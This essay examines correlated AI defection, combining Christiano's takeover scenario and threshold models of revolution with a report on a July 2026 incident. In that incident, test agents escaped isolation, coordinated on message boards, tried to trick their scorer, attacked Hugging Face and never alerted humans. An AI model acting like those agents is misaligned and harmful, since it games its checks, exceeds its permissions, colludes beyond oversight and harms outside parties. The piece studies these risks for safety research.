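# Forecasting correlated AI defection, or building oversight that works without a forecast

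## What is a correlated AI defection, and why might it come without warning?

A correlated AI defection is a hypothetical event in which many AI systems, after a long period of behaving as the people they work for wished, turn against those people's intentions at about the same time. The failures are correlated if several systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently, as houses on one street flood together. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Nobody has seen such an event on the scale that worries researchers. The largest known case of AI agents misbehaving together, the July 2026 attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, was far smaller.

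The problem is unusual because the systems seem well behaved beforehand. If a system behaves well because people would otherwise correct it, years of good behaviour are weak evidence about what it will do once they can't correct it. Scholars of human revolutions faced a similar difficulty decades ago, and much of the argument that defection would come as a surprise draws on their work.

### Christiano's scenario

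The best-known version of the story comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which begins with how developers train machine-learning systems. Training tries out a vast number of policies (ways of turning what a system observes into what it does) and keeps the ones that score well. Some policies might tend to expand their own influence, as a company obsessed with growth does. A capable policy of this kind would also score well, because doing the job properly is a good way to get trusted with more of it. So the training score can't distinguish it from a policy that simply does what its developers wanted.

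How often would training produce such a policy? Christiano wrote that he didn't know. A wide range of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which is a reason to expect a lot of it. On the other hand, training modifies policies a little at a time, and it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough to play along. (To speak of a system's "incentives" in this context is shorthand. It means that the system's actions depend on what it predicts they will bring about, and it implies nothing about feelings.)

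In the early part of the scenario, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to stop people from decommissioning it. People notice and patch the problem. But if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that shows them how large the risk is. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) described how patching could go wrong. If a system wrecks the server it runs on and developers train it not to do that, it might learn to stop misbehaving, or it might learn to avoid only misbehaviour that people can detect and correct. In the second case, it could still misbehave in large and irreversible ways. He thought it unclear which it would learn.

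Meanwhile society hands more and more work to automated systems, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Until then, an influence-seeking system loses by defecting, but afterward it may gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate, and so it stops behaving as intended.

*What failure looks like* places the correlated failure in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Recovery would first become impossible in such a period, and the emergency would also supply the local shock that triggers the failure. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock. Their failure makes the disturbance larger, which pushes more systems into conditions unlike those they met in training, and those systems start to fail too. Frightened people then make mistakes. The systems in this chain don't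 all have to be seeking influence, since some simply malfunction.

Christiano found it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand a correlated defection without a deliberate, large-scale effort to depend less on brittle machines. He warned that this effort might be very expensive.

All of this is a hypothesis, and Christiano treats it as one. He wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely, and in the discussion under the essay he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid disaster. In 2023 he put the probability of the outcomes he was describing at "tens of percent". He also expected that, if the underlying problems are real, clear experimental evidence of them would probably turn up in advance. That is a milder claim than "no warning". Researchers could know for years that systems of a certain kind can defect together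 and still not know in which month they would.

One commenter on *What failure looks like* objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. The commenter added that we might not recover if every world leader launched a coup tomorrow, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Another commenter offered China's Warlord Era as a counterexample, since many military commanders became warlords in the same period without a strong way to coordinate. A later comment narrowed the disagreement to whether enough systems could coordinate while others opposed them. That looks difficult if each system has about the power of a company, but fairly easy if each has the power of a country.

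Mutual policing protects people as long as most of the AI systems doing it stay loyal. In the world Christiano described in 2023, AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because humans are too slow and understand too little of what is going on. If the monitors have the same flaw as the systems they watch, mutual policing is a much weaker objection.

### How a calm population can tip

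Christiano compared correlated AI defection to a human revolt or coup, with two stable states. In one, each system refrains from defecting because the others would crush it. In the other, each system expects the rest to join in, so nothing deters it. Social scientists have long studied populations like this, where what each member does depends on what it expects of the others.

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran used this kind of dependence to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions astonished nearly everyone, including the revolutionaries. He distinguished a person's private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which is the side they openly take. When social pressure makes the two differ, he called it preference falsification.

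In his model, each person chooses a public position $y$, given a private preference $x$, so as to maximise

$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x).$$

$R$ is the reward or punishment for taking a side, and it improves as more people take the same side. $N$ is the satisfaction of being honest, and it shrinks as a person's public position moves away from their private one. The formula leaves out the benefit of living under a better government, because one ordinary person has almost no effect on who governs. So someone who detests the regime may still cheer for it while the opposition is tiny. Once the opposition grows enough, that person switches, which makes switching a little safer for the next person.

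Two of Kuran's numerical cases show how little an observer can learn from public behavior. In both, the whole population publicly supports the government at the start, so the two societies look the same. In the first, the opposition dies out unless people expect it to have more than 50% support, in which case it grows to 80%. In the second, people need only expect more than 20%, and the opposition then grows to include everyone. Kuran measured a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift minus the expected support needed to trigger it, which gives 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

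Kuran's historical examples fit this account. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. A few years earlier, many politically prominent Iranians had rushed to join the Shah's new party while privately resenting it. The events that tip a population can be small. Kuran traced the crowds that gathered in Petrograd in February 1917 to food queues, a factory lockout, idle soldiers and a Women's Day march, all on one day. But he picked these revolutions because they were surprises, so they show that the mechanism can operate, not how common it is.

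In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. In his example, a crowd of 100 people has one person with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 people are rioting.

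If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one person. The replacement raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51.

The general rule is short. If $F(r)$ is the share of people whose threshold is at or below $r$, and $r(t)$ is the share who are rioting at step $t$, then

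$$r(t+1) = F(r(t)),$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter checked that the fragility wasn't a quirk of his neat row of numbers. He took 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25 and gradually increased the spread. The final number of rioters crept up to about six, and then, at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, jumped to nearly 100. He also imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large city whose thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99%. Just over half of those crowds would produce one rioter or none, even though the city never changed.

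He concluded that it is risky to infer individuals' dispositions from what a group has done. A disposition is what a person or system would do in given circumstances, whether or not it has done it yet. His two crowds differ in only one person, yet a newspaper would call one a band of radicals and the other a group of solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

These results come from a model, and the 1978 article did not test them against real riots. They also depend on the assumption that people always act according to their thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) relaxed this assumption by letting people act slightly at random, so that someone might occasionally join too early or fail to join on time. In its simulations, a little individual randomness made the outcome more predictable, because a chance act can carry a cascade across a gap like the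 missing threshold of 1. The same randomness could also start a cascade in a group that had too few instigators, and these effects grew with the size of the group.

### Three routes to simultaneous failure

A threshold model describes one way that many AI systems could fail together. Christiano's story contains two others, and it helps to distinguish the three because they call for different evidence and defences.

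A **common cause** is a single factor that makes many systems fail, even if none of them influences the others. The systems might share a flaw from training, or one emergency might push them all into conditions their training never covered. In the 2023 talk, Christiano worried that all the most capable systems could end up with the same problem.

In a **cascade**, the route that resembles a riot, each system's defection makes others more likely to defect. This can happen because earlier failures make the world stranger and harder to handle, because they show that human control is slipping, or because systems pass messages to one another.

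A **change in incentives** can affect every system at once. Defection isn't worth the risk for any of them while takeover is impossible, but once takeover becomes possible, defection may become worth the risk for all of them on the same day. Each system only needs to notice that people could no longer recover, so they can all defect without one going first and without a shared malfunction.

One way to tell the routes apart is to ask what would happen if every connection between the systems were cut, including their ability to see what the others have done. A cascade would stop, but a common cause could still make the systems defect together. A change in incentives could too, provided that each system can judge from the state of the world that the moment has come and can guess that the others will judge the same, which is easier if they are copies of it.

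The routes would probably combine. A war could disable some systems directly, weaken human oversight enough to change the incentives of others, and leave the rest watching to see which systems defect.

### Where the human analogy holds and where it breaks

Some of the analogy seems to me to hold only in structure, but that structure is useful. Observers see behaviour and have to guess at dispositions, each actor's best move may depend on what the others do, and a population can be close to a tipping point without looking any different. Social pressure has a counterpart too. *What failure looks like* points out that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence.

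The differences are large, however, and they don't all point the same way.

Thresholds vary among humans because people differ, but copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to an input. If Granovetter's square held 100 identical actors with a threshold of 30, nobody would riot unprompted, and the rest would stay out even if outsiders forced 29 of them to riot. If outsiders forced 30, the other 70 would all join in a single step. If the shared threshold were 0, all 100 would act together, without a cascade. Such a population has no early radicals whose small riots would alert anyone. Real copies receive different instructions and see different things, which would spread out their effective thresholds, but we can't assume those thresholds would vary as smoothly as a human crowd's.

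Chance might matter more for machines. Developers usually run language models with some randomness in their output, and they run a great many copies. If the result from Macy and Evtushenko carries over, a very large population would eventually produce an instigator by accident. That could be dangerous if others follow, or useful as a warning if they don't. Whether they follow depends on whether they can observe the defector, and many AI systems can't observe one another.

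The comparison is also weak on punishment. Kuran's citizens keep quiet because they could lose friends, jobs or their freedom by dissenting. An AI system faces retraining or shutdown, which deter it only if it acts to avoid them. Some systems may, but others may have nothing like a fear of punishment, and loosening the controls on those would not release any defection that fear had been holding back. The motives also differ, because Kuran's citizen ignores the revolution's effect on the country, while Christiano's influence-seeking system defects for what it stands to gain from the result.

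The deepest difference is that an AI system that later defects may have nothing to hide beforehand. A person who falsifies a preference, in Kuran's sense, already has a private preference and knows it. The AI system may instead have a disposition that only unfamiliar circumstances bring out, with no internal record of a plan and no effort to conceal one. A secret ballot would have revealed the views of the Shah's reluctant supporters, but it would have nothing to record in a system like this, and the only way to find the disposition might be to reproduce the circumstances. A scheming system, which represents its goal and conceals it, is closer to Kuran's citizen and is easier to imagine detecting by examining its internals.

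### Two research strategies

Researchers who take the scenario seriously can respond in two broad ways.

One is **forecasting**, which means trying to learn in advance which systems would defect, under what conditions, and whether they would do it together. The main hope for forecasting is interpretability, a set of methods for working out from a model's internal activity what it represents or computes. A typical tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on that activity to detect a property such as deception. Nobody could see the private preferences that Kuran described, but interpretability offers researchers a kind of access to models that pollsters never had to citizens.

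The other is **robust design**, meaning safeguards that limit harm even if nobody knows when or why a failure will start. These include running diverse systems, so that one flaw doesn't reach all of them, and circuit breakers, which halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. Rollback returns a model, or the systems it has acted on, to an earlier state. Fallback capacity consists of people, tools or simpler systems that can do essential work while the AI systems are switched off. This strategy descends from Christiano's remark about dependence on machines, and it appeals most to those who expect, as Kuran does, that revolutions will keep surprising people.

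It is unclear whether forecasts of joint defection can become good enough to act on and, if they can't, whether robust design can work without them. The answer may depend on how defection arises. If it has a common cause in a shared model, examining one copy carefully could reveal something about all of them. That would not be enough to predict a cascade, because the outcome depends on the full distribution of thresholds and on who can observe whom. Granovetter's two crowds show how small an error in that distribution can ruin a prediction. Defection caused by a change in incentives depends partly on whether people could still recover, which is a fact outside the models. Fallback capacity directly improves people's ability to recover. If hospitals, power grids and armies can run for a month without AI systems, defection becomes advantageous later than it otherwise would, and nobody has to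 know exactly when that would have been.

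## What did Kuran conclude about prediction, and does planning for surprise follow?

Kuran concluded that people will go on failing to predict when and where revolutions break out, though he thought observers could tell which countries were relatively likely to have one. His argument explains why surprises happen, but it doesn't tell institutions how to prepare for them. Anyone who cites him in favour of robust design is adding a step, which may be a good one but needs premises that the study of revolutions doesn't supply.

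### From hopeful surveys to inevitable surprise

In 1989 Kuran was fairly hopeful about prediction. *Sparks and prairie fires* ends by discussing the complaint that nobody has the data to detect preference falsification. Kuran thought the complaint had some merit, but he also blamed a lack of demand, since nobody collects data that no theory has a use for. Ordinary citizens have little reason to poll their neighbours about their real politics, because polling takes time and money and most of the benefit goes to other people. A research institute is better placed to do it, and the Allensbach Institute in Germany was already working on ways to detect changes in private preferences and measure the gap between private and public ones. Kuran wrote that it might soon be possible to track a society's revolutionary potential.

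He immediately qualified this. Predictions about a society can change what it does, so announcing that revolutionary potential is high might set off a revolution, or it might prompt the government to act decisively and prevent one.

His model shows how the first could happen. Take the society in which the opposition wins everyone over once people expect it to have more than 20% support. Suppose a trusted institute publishes a survey that convinces people that 30% of them are ready to back the opposition. Expected support would then pass 20%, and everyone would join. The forecast of high potential would have been right, but publishing it would also have triggered the shift.

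At least one communist government treated such information as dangerous. In the notes to *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran cited the Czechoslovak government's official bulletin on public opinion. Every issue carried a reminder to researchers that it was not meant for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". So some people had survey data on what citizens thought but kept it secret.

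By 1991 Kuran had become more pessimistic about prediction, or at least more emphatic. One of his theory's predictions was that revolutions will "inevitably continue to catch the world by surprise". Part of his evidence was a survey from February and March 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which the Allensbach Institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, another 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had surprised them completely. These figures probably understate the surprise, because psychologists have found that people who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how well they foresaw it.

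*The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran, 1995) makes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that revolutions will continue to surprise us. The second is that we can still identify countries that are relatively likely to have one. The third is that a model that successfully predicted when and where revolutions would occur would refute Kuran's theory. The third claim matters because a theory of unpredictability can easily become an excuse for every missed forecast unless it specifies what would count against it.

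I don't think Kuran's 1995 position contradicts his hope of 1989. A survey that tracked revolutionary potential would help identify the countries at risk, even if it couldn't show when a revolution would start. His emphasis did change, from a measurement that might soon improve prediction to a limit that better measurement wouldn't remove.

*The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (Kuran, 2011) continued the same theme during the Arab uprisings. It began with Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian vegetable seller who triggered protests across the region by setting himself on fire after a humiliating encounter with the police. According to Project Syndicate's summary of the op-ed, unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences openly. This is a sort of forecast, since it identifies the kind of country where an uprising could happen,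 but it doesn't predict when.

### Knowing who is susceptible and knowing when

Kuran compared his project to medical research into why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. The comparison is useful beyond his purpose, because doctors can identify and treat a patient whose high blood pressure and blocked arteries create a far higher risk than most people of the same age have, even though they can't predict the day of an attack.

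Kuran already distinguishes susceptibility from timing in his equations. In one of his cases, a fifth of the population has the most extreme possible private preference for the opposition, and revolutionary potential is 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest in any of his examples. Yet no revolution occurs, because nobody gains by being the first to speak out. On his account, a change in private preferences can help create the conditions for a revolution but can't start one by itself. A revolution starts when people suddenly expect the opposition to have much more support, or when the rewards and punishments for taking sides change. An observer who knew every citizen's private preference exactly would therefore know that this society was dangerous, but would still have to guess when an event such as a food queue or a police killing might start a revolution.

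Discontent is therefore a poor guide to when a revolution will happen. Kuran cited a study of France by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence from 1830 to 1960. He also pointed out that anyone who explains Iran's revolution by economic disappointment has to account for Turkey, Brazil and India, where the economic shocks of the 1970s also hurt some groups severely but no revolution followed.

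Some observers have correctly judged that a government was susceptible to revolution, but not when it would fall. In *The future of revolutions at the fin-de-siècle*, Foran (1997) wrote that revolution might be just around the corner in some new places, and listed Egypt in brackets with a question mark. Egyptians overthrew Hosni Mubarak fourteen years later. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay in 1969 called *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?* The Soviet Union lasted until 1991. A government that had put its army on alert in 1997 because of Foran's suggestion would have ended the alert long before 2011.

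Kuran's model suggests that better access to people's minds could considerably improve predictions of susceptibility, because it treats private preferences as definite facts that people hide. But the sociologist Charles Kurzman, who collected Iranians' accounts of 1978 and 1979, reported in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004) that Iranians couldn't predict their own behaviour. They asked relatives, friends and strangers what was going on and what they planned to do, because what each person would do depended on the answers. Kurzman distinguished this confusion from ordinary uncertainty, because people in a revolution sense that the rules have changed, while someone betting on a football match knows the rules but not the result.

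One of his examples is a meeting outside Paris on October 22, 1978, less than four months before the monarchy fell. Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal opponent of the Shah, urged Ayatollah Khomeini to accept the Shah's offer of elections and proceed step by step, arguing that the Americans would never allow more. Khomeini insisted that the revolution would succeed completely and soon. Bazargan was astonished but admired his certainty. In December, however, when a visitor asked what would happen if the army kept killing people, Khomeini answered that their duty was to struggle and that the result was with God, so even he, the most confident man in the movement, may not have been making a forecast.

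If Kurzman is right, a secret ballot would have recorded what Iranians wanted but not what they were going to do, because that wasn't settled yet. This is a more serious obstacle to forecasting than concealment, since better access to people's views would not remove it. It also undermines many explanations given after the event. Kurzman noted that explaining an uprising by a set of causes implies that anyone who had recognised those causes at the time would have expected it.

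He did find evidence for the dependence central to Kuran's model. In surveys of a Dutch union movement in the 1970s, a West German antinuclear movement in the 1980s and the East German revolution of 1989, people who expected larger crowds were more likely to protest. The causation could partly run the other way, if people who intend to march persuade themselves that others will. The effect of expectations seems to be small in ordinary elections. So people may act independently for years and become strongly dependent on one another only once normal life breaks down, and data from the calm period would then be of little use for predicting how strong the dependence will be.

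### The replies of 1995, and a simulated test

Kuran's 1995 article appeared in an *American Journal of Sociology* symposium on prediction, and the other two main contributors disagreed with him in different ways.

Randall Collins thought anyone with the right theory and accurate data could make predictions, and in *Prediction in Macrosociology* he offered his own record as proof. His geopolitical theory held that a state with distant commitments and long borders to defend against many rivals strains its resources until it can no longer hold together. He had applied this theory to the Soviet Union in lectures in 1980 and in print in 1986, when most specialists still took its survival for granted.

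This is an impressive forecast, but it doesn't meet Kuran's test. Collins's theory let him predict a trend over decades but gave him no way to pick out 1989 or 1991. His forecast is better read as the most ambitious example of what Kuran thought possible, which was identifying a country likely to explode. One success also isn't enough to judge how reliable the method is. For that we would need to know how many other states have survived when the theory implied they would collapse, and how many have collapsed when it didn't.

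In *To Explain Political Processes*, Charles Tilly criticised the search for a single invariant model that every revolution follows. He wanted scholars to look for smaller causal mechanisms that occur in many kinds of political conflict and combine differently each time. If he is right, a general forecasting model will perform poorly even with perfect data, because revolutions are not all one kind of event. Kuran's bandwagon would be one mechanism among several, powerful in East Germany and perhaps marginal elsewhere.

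Lustick and Miodownik (2019), in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, tested whether Kuran's mechanism does what he claimed by building a computer model in which simulated citizens decide whether to reveal their opposition to a regime. Kuran had left parts of his theory unspecified, so to write the program they had to add some refinements, which they call reasonable but crucial. With these refinements, the simulation produced the pattern familiar from history, in which cascades are rare but spread to nearly everyone when they occur.

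They focused on how much each citizen knows about what the rest of the population is doing, a factor Kuran had only implied. This knowledge was crucial to the chance of a cascade. The early followers, who join soon after the first movers, mattered most. How far they could see affected whether a cascade happened, and how complete it was, considerably more than the first movers' influence did.

A simulation can't show that real revolutions work this way, and because Lustick and Miodownik had to refine the theory, they tested a version that is partly their own. If the result holds, though, a forecaster would need to find the people who would be second and third to act, and then work out whose behaviour those people can observe. Opinion polls don't collect this information, and secret police tend to watch agitators, who on this account are the less informative group.

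### What forecasters have managed since

Many political scientists have given up on forecasting revolutions. *Explaining the Unexpected* (2014) compares the scholarship around the uprisings of 1989 and 2011, and accepts that nobody should expect scholars to predict such extraordinary events. But over the same decades, other researchers built statistical models that forecast political instability more broadly, and some of them work rather well.

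The best-known forecasting model comes from Jack Goldstone and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They examined the onsets of civil wars and democratic reversals worldwide from 1955 to 2003. Two years ahead, their model distinguished the countries that would become unstable from those that would stay stable with over 80% accuracy. Regime type was the strongest predictor among only a few variables, which also included infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and state discrimination against minorities.

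This seems to favor Collins over Kuran, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that the model forecasts democratic reversals and civil wars, which don't include a peaceful revolution that replaces a dictatorship with a democracy, like Czechoslovakia's in 1989. The model also rates partial democracies torn by factions as most at risk and full autocracies as comparatively safe, while Kuran's theory concerns calm autocracies whose citizens hide what they think. The model could be excellent at forecasting the events it covers and still miss those cases.

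The other reason is arithmetical and applies to forecasting any rare event. Goldstone and his colleagues used a case-control design that compared each onset with three stable cases, so onsets made up a quarter of their sample, a far larger share than in the real world.

Suppose a model catches 80% of onsets (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 80% of the quiet cases (its specificity). Write $s$ for sensitivity, $c$ for specificity and $p$ for the share of cases that really are onsets. Then the share of alarms that turn out to be right is

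$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

In a sample where a quarter of the cases are onsets, this comes to 57%. Now suppose onsets occur in 2% of country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. Out of 1,000 country-years, 20 contain an onset, and the model flags 16 of them. It also flags 196 of the 980 country-years without an onset. That makes 212 alarms, of which 16, or about 7.5%, are right. With 160 countries, the model would flag about 34 every year, and two or three of those would have a crisis.

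For half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 80% of onsets, the model would need a specificity of about 98.4%. If there were just one onset in 1,000 country-years, only 0.4% of the original model's alarms would be correct.

The model is still useful for identifying which countries are susceptible. An alarm raises a country's probability of crisis from 2% to 7.5%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.5%, so flagged countries are roughly fifteen times as likely to have a crisis as the rest. But a crisis is still unlikely in a flagged country, so an alarm would be a bad reason to evacuate an embassy.

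Scoring forecasts is harder than the formula suggests, because forecasts can alter what they predict, and the score is then little evidence of the model's quality. A warning that leads a government or a mediator to head off a crisis is recorded as a false alarm, while one that frightens investors and soldiers into behaviour that brings the crisis on is recorded as a success.

Newer systems make more specific forecasts about timing. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo developed the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for small squares of territory. I doubt this satisfies Kuran's condition for being wrong, because wars already under way tend to continue, and a system can score well by predicting that they will.

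It is harder to predict an outbreak in a country that has been at peace. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh named this difficulty in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022). They used an algorithm to sort more than four million newspaper articles by topic, and predicted conflict from changes in the topics covered. News coverage helps in countries with no recent violence, where the history of violence can't. But these outbreaks are rare, so the base-rate arithmetic fully applies. Newspapers also report public behaviour, which is misleading when people are afraid.

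A correlated AI defection would be an extreme case of the hard problem. Goldstone and his colleagues had more than a hundred onsets to learn from, but so far there have been no large-scale defections by AI systems. Without past cases, nobody can estimate how often such defections occur or how sensitive an alarm for them would be.

### Does planning for surprise follow?

Kuran's 1989 paper closes with a call for further research, and it discusses policy only in terms of how governments might react to a prediction. The advice that institutions should stop trying to predict revolutions and plan for surprise is an inference from his work that he didn't draw there. It rests on how hard the timing of revolutions has been to predict, and it holds only if precautions exist, are affordable, and work without a forecast to trigger them.

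Building codes in earthquake country satisfy all of these. Seismologists can't name the day of the next large earthquake, but engineers know how to reinforce a building, the reinforcement adds a modest amount to the cost, and it works at whatever hour the ground moves. (Even so, the codes are stricter in some places than in others, because seismologists can map where earthquakes are likely. Ignorance of the date didn't make knowledge of susceptibility worthless.)

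Kuran argued that a government can't respond to a sudden, massive loss of support quickly enough to win people back. The Shah abolished a ministry and jailed some of his former ministers as the demonstrations grew, and a more sweeping change of course would have convinced nobody. If a cascade moves faster than people can improvise a response, only precautions prepared beforehand can help, and they can't depend on people meeting first to decide what to do.

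The numbers from the forecasting example make affordability more exact. A precaution is worth buying in a country when its yearly cost is less than the probability of a crisis multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent. Without a forecast, that probability is 2% in every country. With the forecast, it is 7.5% in flagged countries and about 0.5% in the others.

So if the precaution costs less than 0.5% of the loss it would prevent, every country should take it, whatever the model's output. If it costs more than 7.5%, no country should, even after an alarm. The forecast changes a country's decision only when the cost falls between those figures. The case for robust design without forecasting is therefore strongest when safeguards are cheap relative to the disaster, while forecasting is worthwhile when they are moderately expensive. Nobody knows what these thresholds are for AI systems,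 although a very large potential loss would justify considerable spending even at a low probability.

I find the remaining premise, that precautions work unaided, the easiest to doubt, and Kuran's own history illustrates why. The Tsar's government planned for unrest by keeping a huge garrison in Petrograd to help the police defend the regime. The soldiers would be there when an uprising came, even if nobody had predicted its date. Both supporters and opponents of the Tsar considered the army reliable. But by early 1917 the regiments that normally guarded the capital were at the front, and most of their replacements were new recruits, less well trained and closer in mood to the civilian population. When the government sent these replacement regiments to control the crowds in February, they quickly disintegrated.

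The garrison's recruits came from the same population they were meant to control, much as an AI monitor might share its training with the systems it watched. Someone who had found out what the recruits privately thought would have learned that the garrison was unreliable in time to replace it, even without knowing when the revolution would begin.

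## What does the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. (An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.) OpenAI had meant each agent to have no access to the internet or to the other agents. The case is a fair test of both strategies because OpenAI had warning signs that could have supported a forecast and safeguards that didn't depend on one, but neither prevented the attack.

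Most public knowledge of the attack comes from two reports published on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are at METR, which studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

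### From a note in May to 700 attackers

According to OpenAI, the trouble began during training on May 12, when an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to an internal service that many of them shared, and on July 4 their heavy activity took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. It also closed the flaw it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

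The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of July 8, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help, which started the main new message board. After three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

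Many of the early messages were questions and requests for help. By July 10 most of them concerned ways to trick the scorer, the program that the agents expected to grade their work. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts to cheat. Early on July 11 one agent extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and another did the same and reported it on the board. About 20% of the agents on the board were then involved in the attack. By the afternoon the vast majority were, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. Among the messages that their classifier rated as highly important, the share was about 90%.

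### Who refused, and who warned anyone?

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. The rest of the 700 agents had arrived later.

So at most 53 of the 533 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else. Nobody has published a full count of refusals. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and avoided it entirely. Another decided that restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines would be unethical, but kept using the access it had improperly obtained. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a real person.

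The agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was out of scope, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

None of the agents warned a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts of what they did and wrote found only three to six agents that had considered it. One wrote that reporting wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one, and some took their concerns to the message board instead. This is evidence against the idea, raised in reply to Christiano's scenario, that AI systems would police one another. But these agents were mostly copies of a single model, and it is unknown how many would have used an obvious reporting channel if OpenAI had provided one.

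### Common cause or cascade?

The test that separates a common cause from a cascade is to cut the connections between the agents. OpenAI accidentally did part of this on July 6, when it rebuilt the shared service and erased the old message board. The agents started a new board on July 8, within about a day of the tests resuming, and a second several hours later, whose founder didn't know about the first. Their readiness to cheat and to look for help evidently didn't depend on any one conversation.

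About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one training run.

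The tasks were also a common cause. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ($0.93/198$ divided by $0.07/700$, ignoring differences in how many agents worked on each task or for how long). Some of the unsolved tasks may only be very hard, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into by the permitted route at all.

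A common cause can explain why hundreds of agents were trying to cheat, but they needed the board to all turn to the same company on the same day. The board made one agent's discovery available to everyone, and agents used it to divide up the work and give one another assignments. A single coordinating agent issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 out of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to that agent. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, however long it ran.

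Whether this was a cascade in Granovetter's sense is harder to say, because the agents might have read the same news and reached the same conclusion independently. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
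| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents seem to have joined because the attack looked useful for something they were already trying to do. Direct recruitment appears in only a quarter of cases. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and an agent's stated reason may leave out other influences. The agent that cited both its impossible task and its peers gave a common cause and a social one in the same line.

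The jump from 20% to over 90% doesn't show whether the agents copied one another either, because a shared announcement would produce the same curve. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by giving new agents the same opportunity and varying how many others seemed to be taking it, but no such experiment has appeared. The best reading of the evidence is that common causes made the agents ready to cheat and communication directed them to one target. It remains unproven that agents joined simply because many others had.

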